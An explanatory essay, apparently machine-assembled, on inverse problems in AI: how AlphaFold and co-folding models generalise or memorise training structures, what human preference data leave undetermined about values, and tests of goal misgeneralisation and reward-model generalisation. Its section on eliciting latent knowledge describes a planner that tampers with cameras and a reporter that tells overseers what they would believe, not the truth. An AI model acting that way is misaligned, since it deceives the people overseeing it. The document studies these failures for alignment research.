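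### Related sequences as measurements

An alignment contains information about a protein's shape because residues that touch tend to change together during evolution. If a mutation makes one residue larger, for example, a smaller partner may restore the fit. Their two columns in the alignment then vary together, which suggests that the residues are close in space. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenFold* that early methods could infer structure from such correlations without experimental structures.

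The forward operator for an MRI scan comes from known physics. Nobody has an exact formula for how a protein's shape influences its evolution, so AlphaFold2 has to learn from the same examples both how to interpret an alignment and which shapes are plausible. Users therefore can't calculate how badly a predicted shape fits the data, as they could for a scan, and rely instead on the model's confidence scores.

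Enough sequences can outweigh the prior, as repeated readings can in the three-pixel problem. If each sequence favours the true fold over a familiar wrong one by a factor of 1.2, about 38 sequences offset a prior that makes the familiar fold 1,000 times more probable. Real sequences share ancestors, so they provide less independent evidence than this calculation assumes.

### Retraining without whole kinds of structure

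Most proteins contain α-helices, in which the chain coils, and β-sheets, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. A fold is the arrangement of these pieces and the way the chain connects them. The CATH classification sorts domains, the compact units of proteins, by increasingly specific criteria. A domain's class depends mainly on its proportions of helix and sheet. Its architecture is the arrangement of those pieces in space. Its topology, which is roughly its fold, also includes how they are connected. The most specific level groups domains that share an ancestor.

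OpenFold is a version of AlphaFold2 that other researchers can train. Its training data included about 132,000 unique experimental structures, and its lDDT-Cα score on a standard test set was 0.911, compared with 0.913 for AlphaFold2. lDDT-Cα runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a prediction reproduces the distances between nearby residues. OpenFold reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy in 3 per cent of the training time, so Ahdritz and colleagues could retrain it many times on reduced data.

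Removing most of the training structures at random lowered the model's score only slightly. With 10,000 protein chains, 7.6 per cent of the total, it scored more than 0.81 after a short training run, compared with a peak of 0.83 after a longer run on the full data. With only 1,000 chains, it scored 0.64.

The researchers then withheld whole kinds of structure from their data, which covered 1,385 topologies and 42 architectures. In one series of experiments, they removed 100 random topologies and tested the models on one chain from each. In another, they removed five architectures and tested the models on 100 chains from them. In each series, they also trained models on smaller and smaller shares of the remaining topologies or architectures. Separately, they trained one model on 15,400 mainly helical chains and another on 21,100 chains made mainly of sheets, and tested each on domains from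 neither class, many of which contain a lot of both helix and sheet. None of the models could use templates, which are known structures of similar proteins.

A model trained on 5 per cent of the remaining topologies (2,000 chains) scored nearly 0.6 on the withheld ones. A model trained on a single architecture also scored nearly 0.6 on architectures it had never seen. The two single-class models scored above 0.7. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 on different proteins in a 2018 competition.

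Each series had its own test proteins, so Ahdritz and colleagues also ran the models on the standard test set:

| Share of remaining groups used in training | Topology series | Architecture series |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 0.795 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.763 |
| 10% | 0.678 | 0.627 |
| 5% | 0.567 | 0.586 |

On the same set, the helix-trained model scored 0.689 and the sheet-trained model 0.713. Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity. The model trained on 10 per cent of topologies, about 6,400 chains, scored only slightly higher than the one trained on 1,000 random chains (0.64).

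Ahdritz and colleagues attribute the results to shared local structure. They think the model learns mostly from local patterns in alignments and short fragments, not from whole folds, much as some image models recombine patches. Two other observations support this. During training, the model learned to predict ten-residue fragments well before it could predict whole proteins. Reducing the variety of the training data also harmed predictions of overall shape more than predictions of fragments.

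The withheld topologies were therefore mostly new combinations of familiar parts. The class experiments come closer to withholding the parts, but the mainly helical chains still contained some sheets, and the mainly sheet chains some helices. When the helix-trained model predicted a protein made almost entirely of sheets, it failed to form them properly and inserted a small false helix. The sheet-trained model put a false sheet into a helical protein. Neither prediction was completely wrong, but both replaced an unfamiliar feature with a familiar one. Because lDDT-Cα compares distances between nearby atoms, a prediction can score fairly well despite errors in its overall arrangement.

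### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two folds. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH, for instance, forms a bundle of helices until the protein binds its target, and then becomes a β-sheet. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 such proteins. OpenFold's training set contained both structures of all 92, so AlphaFold2's probably did too.

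A method counted as successful on a protein if it produced both structures at least once. AlphaFold2 with standard settings succeeded on 11 proteins, and its successor, AlphaFold3, on 7. The best method, AF-cluster, which runs AlphaFold2 on small groups of similar sequences from the alignment, succeeded on 18. All the methods together succeeded on 32 proteins, or 35 per cent, after more than 280,000 predictions.

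A lack of evidence does not fully explain the failures. A separate analysis had found correlations specific to each fold in the alignments of 56 of the proteins, but AlphaFold2 still failed to produce both folds for 35 of them. Having a structure in the training data also does not guarantee that the model will predict it.

Some of the successes seem to come from memorised structures. Chakravarty and colleagues gave AlphaFold2 only the sequence of RfaH's switching end, with no related sequences. All 25 single-pass predictions were helix bundles, although the isolated end forms a β-sheet in experiments. With the whole protein and its alignment, the model predicted a sheet after one pass and helices only after its prediction was fed back in for refinement. The alignment thus favoured the sheet, and the helices probably came from a structure stored in the network's weights during training.

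Other researchers have proposed that AlphaFold2 learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how stable each structure is. One argument for this is that the network could identify accurate structures among varied models of 283 proteins. On fold switchers, however, Chakravarty and colleagues found that it selected the more stable fold only half the time, no better than chance. Its confidence scores were also misleading. About 30 per cent of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither known structure, but nearly 70 per cent of its highest-ranked predictions matched neither.

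AlphaFold did worse on proteins outside its training data, succeeding on one of seven. This is weak evidence by itself. If the true success rate were still 35 per cent, one success or none in seven would occur about 23 per cent of the time, and five of the seven were relatives of RfaH. The failure on the human protein BCCIPα is more informative. BCCIPα shares 80 per cent of its sequence with BCCIPβ but has a completely different known structure. More than half of 3,755 predictions for BCCIPα had the structure of BCCIPβ, and none had its known structure. Because the sequences are so similar, the alignments may barely distinguish the two proteins. It is also possible that BCCIPα takes the predicted shape when it is alone, since researchers determined its structure while it was bound to another protein.

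Bryant and Noé provided clearer evidence by retraining AlphaFold2's network without the proteins' alternative structures, producing a model called CFold. According to the review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, CFold correctly predicted 57 per cent of the withheld structures, but its successes involved small to moderate changes in shape. Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested CFold on eight fold switchers, each with only one of its folds in the training set. The review reports that CFold systematically failed on proteins of this kind, and that EigenFold, a diffusion model, handles local rearrangements well but fold switchers poorly.

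### Ligand tests graded by similarity

Newer models such as AlphaFold3 also predict how a protein binds a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug. Researchers often grade the test cases for these models by their similarity to the training data instead of retraining the models. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after the training cutoff of the four models tested. Its similarity score compares each ligand's shape, chemical features and binding site with those in the training data.

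IPT Online's trade article *Co-Folding Models* reports that accuracy fell almost linearly as similarity to the training data decreased, to about 20 per cent success for the most novel poses. A pose is the position and orientation of the ligand. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) uses a typical definition of success, which requires a prediction to place the ligand's atoms within about 2 Å (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions and to reproduce its contacts with the protein. The most novel group is small, with 76 complexes below 20 per cent similarity in the public version, Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, compared with 477 above 80 per cent. With 76 cases, a success rate of 20 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

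Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand poses. According to the abstract of their 2025 preprint, reproduced on PREreview, the problem is worst for ligands seen in only one binding site. The models do somewhat better on cofactors, helper molecules that bind many proteins. A model that has seen a ligand in a single site has little information about which features can vary separately, as did the image model that had seen small shapes only as triangles.

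However, a decline in accuracy doesn't prove that a model is copying. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) points out that Runs N' Poses calculates similarity to the training data once for each complex, from the experimentally determined pose. This measures how similar the correct answer is to the training data, but not whether a wrong answer came from it. The paper therefore scores each predicted pose by its similarity to the nearest training ligand.

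It is also unclear which part of a complex has to be familiar. *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) measures familiarity separately for the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemistry, alongside the benchmark's combined score. *MIRAGE* (2026) studied a related task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds, and found that accuracy depended on whether the protein family was familiar, not on whether the ligand was. In unfamiliar families, the correlation between predicted and measured strengths was 0.26 higher for novel ligands than for familiar ones, though the uncertainty was large (a 95 per cent interval of 0.01 to 0.50). This does not refute Škrinjar and colleagues, because the paper tested only one measure of ligand similarity and binding strength differs from pose.

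Current models can also place many new ligands correctly. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 on ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, using structures determined after the models' training cutoffs. Each model placed more than half of the ligands to within 2 Å. But all the ligands bound the same protein, and the models missed rare changes in its shape.

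### What the two designs can separate

OpenFold and CFold provide the better evidence about cause, because the researchers controlled which structures were missing from the training data. Removing structures also shrinks the training set, but the experiments with random subsets help separate that effect from the loss of variety. The disadvantage is that both models use AlphaFold2's design, which dates from 2021.

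Test complexes can be graded by their similarity to the training data without retraining current models. But complexes unlike the training data may also be harder for other reasons, such as larger ligands or more flexible proteins. One check would be to run the same cases through a docking program that does not learn from known complexes. If its accuracy fell by as much, the unfamiliar complexes would probably be harder for these other reasons. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* found that the newer models generally outperform conventional docking but still have difficulty with new binding poses.

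### How much depends on the alignment

For proteins in general, accuracy depends on the amount of sequence evidence. Chakravarty and colleagues cite the original AlphaFold2 paper's finding that reliable predictions need at least 32 aligned sequences. AF-cluster, which often uses ten or fewer, found the helical fold in four of the five RfaH relatives that switch, but always with low confidence. It also predicted helices in two relatives that do not switch. The docking study found that AlphaFold3 relies heavily on varied alignments, while Chai-1 and Boltz-1 do not.

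These findings do not show how accuracy on a new fold changes with the number of sequences in the alignment. A direct test would withhold folds from training, then test the model on them with alignments of different sizes. The OpenFold experiments varied the training structures but not alignment size. The good scores on withheld topologies may therefore depend on informative alignments, which can outweigh a mismatched prior, as measured data did in the MRI experiments. Ahdritz and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that AlphaFold2's design works for problems without such evolutionary evidence.

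A larger alignment can make the alternative fold of a fold-switching protein harder to find. Chakravarty and colleagues report that large alignments carry a strong signal for the dominant fold, while smaller ones, limited to close relatives, carry more signal for the alternative. They suggest training AlphaFold2 to associate alignments of different sizes with different folds.

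## What human judgements leave undetermined about values

Learning what people value from their judgements is also an inverse problem. The values are the hidden signal, the judgements are the measurements, and the forward operator is the mental process that turns values into judgements. As with protein evolution, nobody has an exact formula for this process, so researchers assume a simple one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Where the choices don't determine the scores, the scores depend on the reward model's structure and training.

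### What comparisons can determine

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers a and b, it gives

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards r give a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Solving for the difference gives

r(x, a) − r(x, b) = ln[P / (1 − P)]

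With enough comparisons, choice frequencies reveal the difference in reward for every pair of answers that people compared, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that they reveal nothing more. Adding the same number to the rewards of all answers to a prompt leaves the choice frequencies unchanged, because the number cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not whether both are good or both are harmful.

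The same problem affects groups of answers that nobody compared with each other. If judges compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, adding 10 to the reward of every poem does not change any prediction for the training data. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that rewards for different items or features are comparable only if similar training comparisons connect them.

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes the units of reward by assuming a particular amount of noise in people's choices. If the noise is unknown, doubling both the rewards and the noise leaves the choice frequencies unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) removes this ambiguity by using judgements of how often single answers exceed two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the lower one in 84 per cent of judgements and the upper one in 50 per cent.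 If the noise is Gaussian, the answer's average reward and the standard deviation of the noise must both be 1.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a reward model that fits the data perfectly matches people's true preferences on the kinds of pairs in the data. The guarantee does not cover other pairs, where the prediction depends on how the reward model generalises.

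### Two features that always occur together

Suppose the reward of an answer is w1·f1 + w2·f2, where f1 is 1 if the answer is true and f2 is 1 if it sounds convincing. In the training data, every true answer sounds convincing and no false answer does. Judges prefer the true and convincing answers 88 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a difference in reward of 2. The data therefore imply that w1 + w2 = 2 but do not determine w1 − w2.

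| Weights (w1, w2) | True and convincing preferred to neither | Only true preferred to only convincing |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 88% | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 50% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 12% |

A common tie-breaker is to choose the weights with the smallest norm, which minimises w1² + w2². This gives (1, 1), whose sum of squares is 2, compared with 4 for each of the other two rows. This reward model gives a reward of 1 both to a new answer that is true but unconvincing and to one that is convincing but false. It predicts a tie whether people care only about truth or only about how an answer sounds. Those two sets of values lead to the same training judgements, so no learning method can be right in both cases, just as no method can recover both of two signals that give the same measurements.

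More comparisons of the same kind do not help, but a single comparison between the two new answers does. If the weights are (1 + c, 1 − c) and c has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one vote for the true answer moves the most probable weights from (1, 1) to about (1.52, 0.48). If 88 of 100 judges choose the true answer, the most probable weights become about (1.97, 0.03).

Pukdee and colleagues derive an error bound for linear rewards such as this one that is inversely proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In the example, this eigenvalue measures how much the compared answers differ along the direction (1, −1). It is zero if the features always coincide, and grows in proportion to the share of comparisons that separate them. Even a large data set can therefore leave the features' weights poorly determined if only a few of its comparisons separate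 the features.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

People's actions are another source of evidence. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, and looks for a reward that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Let the vector R list the reward of each state. The matrix P_π contains the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a contains those for some other action a. Future rewards count for less by a factor γ per step. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a and in every state,

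(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state under the policy. The condition means that taking action a next, instead of the policy's action, never raises the expected total. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it, so someone who cared about nothing could have behaved the same way. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how Ng and Russell chose among the remaining rewards. Their preferences act as a prior, favouring rewards that made the observed policy much better than the alternatives, and small rewards that were nonzero in only a few states.

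Some of the ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of four states with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) or (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The two lists differ only in their units and zero point and lead to the same behaviour in every environment.

Potential shaping is also harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that optimal policies stay the same if one assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

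R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra terms cancel from one step to the next, so over an endless path only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best path does not change.

Other ambiguities matter only for some uses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward leave a given kind of data unchanged, then checks whether those changes would affect the intended use. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 2.5, or of 1, 2 and 100. A judge who never makes mistakes ranks them the same way in both cases. But an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 1.75 in the first case and 50.5 in the second, so it is better than a certain 2 only in the second.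 Bradley–Terry noise makes the data more informative, because the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the difference between rewards.

The ambiguity becomes more serious when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or Y with equal probability, and we can learn from the data only that its average reward is 1. The rewards of X and Y could be 2 and 0, or −98 and 100. Which pair is correct makes no difference in the original environment. In a new environment where the action always leads to X, the action is worth 2 in the first case and −98 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be arbitrary for every action whose consequences have changed.

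This result applies to rewards that depend on the outcome of an action and to data, such as observed policies, that reveal only averages over outcomes. A judge who compared X with Y directly would remove the ambiguity in this example. Observing several environments can also help. If X has a probability of 80 per cent in a second environment and the average reward there is 1.6, the two averages imply rewards of 2 for X and 0 for Y. Amin and Singh prove that, when rewards depend only on the state, a small number of well-chosen environments can determine the rewards except for their units and zero point, but they assume that the person always acts optimally and has some preferences.

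### Preferences and mistakes

Someone who loses a game of chess may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this ambiguity extends to all behaviour. They model a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R).

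Every reward is compatible with every policy a person might follow, because some planner would produce that policy from that reward. Observing more behaviour cannot help, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows the complete policy. Whatever policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, some compatible reward gives that policy a loss at least half the worst possible loss.

One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length K of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Applying p to R takes only a short extra program, so for some constant c₁

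K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

But a short program can also turn π into a useless explanation. One such explanation is that the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other. Another is that the person wants nothing and follows π regardless. Both satisfy

K(useless pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

They are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both the true reward and the true planner also gives an explanation of similar length, in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want and consistently fails to get it.

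Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the result about reversed signs does not depend on it.

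Even a small difference in length can matter. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times more probable a priori. But such differences depend on the programming language, and they may not favour the true explanation.

### Further assumptions and other kinds of data

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the inference needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which they call normative assumptions. People evidently share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. The Bradley–Terry model also includes one, which is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. This rules out the reversed explanation, but it means that every consistent bias is treated as a preference. If judges consistently mistake confidence for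 truth, the fitted model represents them as valuing confidence.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, relaxes this assumption by allowing for limited attention. The log odds of choosing a over b become

η + β(r(a) − r(b))

Here β measures how closely the judge attends to the relevant difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a preference for longer answers. If β is 0.1 and η is 0, a judge comparing two answers whose rewards differ by 2 will prefer the higher-reward answer only 55 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model would infer a difference of 0.2. Since β and η can vary between pairs, any set of rewards can fit the data perfectly with suitable values of η, so comparisons alone cannot show whether a difference is unimportant or is important but was overlooked by the judges.

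Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B and A to C with log odds of 0.1 each, but they prefer B to C with log odds of 0.5 because that difference is easier to notice. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. B therefore ranks above A, although the majority chose the better option in every pair.

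Xing proposes recording response times as additional evidence. In an experiment with 25 people and 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, the average response took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Response time therefore gave information about the size of the difference, which a single choice did not. But the bars were in plain view, so the experiment does not show whether response times would reveal a flaw that a judge never noticed.

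Differences between people create another ambiguity. Suppose half of one group ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both groups. But everyone's second choice is B in the first group and A in the second, which matters to anyone looking for a compromise. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify such a mixture of preferences, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three answers.

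### Two reporters that agree on every training case

The table of weights was based on judges being able to tell which answer was true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), consider cases where they cannot. A model predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever has happened. The model may represent the tampering internally, because predicting the picture requires that information. ARC wants to train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions using this internal information.

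Suppose the cameras are monitoring a diamond. The reporter is trained on the answers people give when they watch videos of simple situations and record whether the diamond is still there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, converts the model's internal information into a true answer. Another, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the human simulator, predicts what the cameras will show and what a person would conclude from it. As long as people answer the training questions correctly, the two reporters give the same answers to all of them. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a photograph that looks the same on camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

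Truth and human belief coincide in training, like the two features in the earlier example, but they are harder to separate. Only cases in which people believe something false could distinguish them, and people would label those cases wrongly. Labellers with more sensors could correct some of these labels, but a reporter that simulated the better-informed labellers would fit the new data too.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the model's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses this state only as a source of random numbers. The reporter uses them to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary with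 the state but don't reveal what the model has represented about the tampering.

These arguments show that the training data permit a human simulator, but they don't show that training would produce one. If the model's internal concepts resemble human concepts, translating them might be easier than simulating a person's reasoning. If the concepts are very different, simulation might be easier, and a preference for simple reporters would then wrongly select the simulator.

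### Learning the prior

Paul Christiano's 2020 proposal "Learning the prior" would let human judgement, instead of a network's built-in tendencies, determine how a model generalises. It searches for a text z of background knowledge and assumptions that maximises

log p_H(z) + Σ log p_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

The first term measures how plausible people find z before they see the data. The second measures how well people who rely on z predict the known answers yᵢ to the questions xᵢ. People then use the best z to answer new questions. Since this would be slow, other models learn to imitate people's judgements, and people can check a random sample of the new answers. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes the aim as producing answers like those a human would give after learning from all the model's data.

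In the two-feature example, one text might state that judges value truth and another that they value a convincing style. The two texts predict the training choices equally well, so the second term is the same for both. If people consider the first text nine times as plausible, the method selects it, whereas the smallest-norm rule gave both features equal weight. The data still don't determine the choice, which now rests on an explicit human judgement that others can examine.

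*Imitative Generalisation* calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". A text containing everything a large network learns from its data could be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need other models' help to judge its plausibility. A powerful search might also find a text that is persuasive but false. Storing the knowledge in a network would save space, but people would then have to find out what the network represents. One possible condition for safety, raised in a comment exchange with Geoffrey Irving under *notes on learning the prior*, is that something like a solution to ARC's problem works, so that the model acts only on knowledge people can interpret. People may also give too little weight to a possibility they have never encountered, in which case replacing the network's prior with theirs would not recover that possibility.

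## Tests of reward models and oversight outside their training data

Human judgements may fit several sets of values, but a trained system has to act on one of them. Researchers can find out which one by withholding some cases from training and observing what the system does on them. The clearest experiments withhold the cases where two possible goals would lead to different behaviour.

### A coin that never moved

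Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts at the left end of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so going right earned the same reward as going to the coin, much as truth and a convincing style earned the same reward in the two-feature example. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

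This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal. The training levels lacked only coins in other places. The reward was correct and every training level contained a coin, so neither a faulty reward nor an unfamiliar object explains the result.

Other tests show that when the training data fit more than one goal, the agents' design and training method determined which one they learned. Each agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that predicted future reward. The critic predicted more reward near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to its prediction. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor ran through it in all 114 trials, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The same training had thus led the actor and the critic to different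 wrong goals. In another game, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, although nothing in training favoured colour over shape.

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the agent's failure to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which independently replicated the CoinRun result, reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained to find cheese near the top right corner kept relying on its location unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training.

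If cases that separate the intended goal from a proxy are too rare to be useful in ordinary training, a training method can search for them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that favour levels where the agent scores far below the best possible score. These methods increased the share of separating levels and in some cases corrected the agent's goal, whereas training on randomly drawn levels did not.

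### Asking which goal was meant

Concept extrapolation is meant to correct a learned goal without rewards from the new environment. The method is to find several goals that fit the training data, find new cases where they conflict, and either ask a person which goal is right or try to satisfy all of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested ACE, a proprietary algorithm for doing this, in *CoinRun*.

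The details of ACE are not public, but the researchers describe a related published method, DivDis, which trains one network to make several predictions. All the predictions must fit the training data, while a penalty discourages them from agreeing on new, unlabelled examples. In the two-feature example, this would push one prediction towards depending only on truth and another towards depending only on style.

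The ACE agent first trained on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and ACE produced two candidate goals, one corresponding to reaching the end and the other to reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing a typical picture for each, and the agent then trained on its own estimate of the chosen reward. Without a human choice, a "prudent" version pursued the average of the two goals.

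| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy of always moving right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did 3.6 percentage points better than a policy that ignores the coin, so it reached most coins by accident. One human choice raised the margin to 16.2 points. The best agent still missed 28 per cent of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues do not compare it with an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to a lack of skill. Two of them worked at Aligned AI, a company that promotes the approach, and there seems to be no independent replication. The method also needs access to the new environment before deployment, and a person who can recognise the intended goal in a picture.

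To make the coin its goal, an agent also needs some representation of the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that ordinary CoinRun agents lack one. They let an agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. It mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came to the coin. Asking when observations were unusual worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain, but neither beat asking at random times.

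The researchers then trained two helpers directly on the new levels to decide when to call the expert. One took the screen as input, and the other took only the agent's internal representation of it. The helper with the screen called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper with the internal representation did so 6.1 per cent of the time with a coin and 13.4 per cent without one, mostly near ledges. The agent had apparently discarded information about the coin that was on the screen throughout training. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from one layer of the network and from how one helper learned to use it.

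ACE worked from recorded images, which still contained the coin. The missing concept can also come from a model with broader training. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer what people wanted from the behaviour they preferred and rejected. A robot then treats an unfamiliar situation like the training situation most similar to it in terms of that intent. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching situations by appearance or general meaning.

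### New subjects and misleading cues

Language models learn many concepts in pretraining, so a reward model built on a language model may generalise much further than an agent trained only on a video game. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* with 69 pairs of training and test sets. Their reward models had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

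Some pairs of training and test sets differed in subject, difficulty or format. After training on Python problems, a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters picked the better answer to 84 per cent of US history questions. Trained instead on easy pattern puzzles, it scored 75 per cent on much harder ones.

Other pairs tested whether the model distinguished following instructions from features that usually accompany it. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, the model preferred blatantly disobedient responses when the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for disobeying. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and it favoured responses that repeated human misconceptions. Its good results on new subjects were therefore not evidence that it had learned to judge whether a response followed instructions.

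The pretrained model's expectations may explain part of this. Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model with a rule that always picks the response the original language model considers more probable. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70 per cent of the test examples, but correctly judged which response better followed the instruction on only 66 per cent. Larger models did better on new subjects, but not on the pairs designed to expose such errors, and their mistakes overlapped more with the rule's. Clymer and colleagues suggest that models learn features more easily in training if those features are common in pretraining text, though they call their evidence for this weak.

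They also measured how much of a model's ability each training method brings out:

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

The score is (S − Z) / T, where S is the accuracy on the test set after training on the other set, Z is the accuracy of the familiarity rule, and T is the accuracy after training on examples like those in the test. Accuracies of 70, 50 and 90 per cent, respectively, give a score of 22 per cent. The highest achievable average across the 15 pairs in the final benchmark was about 48 per cent. A standard fine-tuning method scored 4 per cent. The best method, which finds a direction in the model's internal activations that separates good responses from bad ones, scored 12 per cent and was close to chance or worse on 6 of the pairs. The researchers deliberately chose pairs on which standard fine-tuning generalised poorly, so these figures describe difficult cases.

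T was close to 100 per cent for most of the 69 pairs, even though the researchers used at most 650 examples to measure it. The models could therefore usually make the right distinction, but training on other data had not led them to do so. This conclusion is tentative because even a few hundred examples may teach a model something new.

### Harder tasks and weaker supervisors

A shift in difficulty matters for oversight because people can check easy work more reliably than hard work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy examples often did well on hard ones, sometimes as well as models trained on hard examples. They tested seven measures of difficulty, including school grade. Hard examples are also more expensive to label and contain more errors, so training on easy ones can be the better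 choice even when only performance on hard ones matters.

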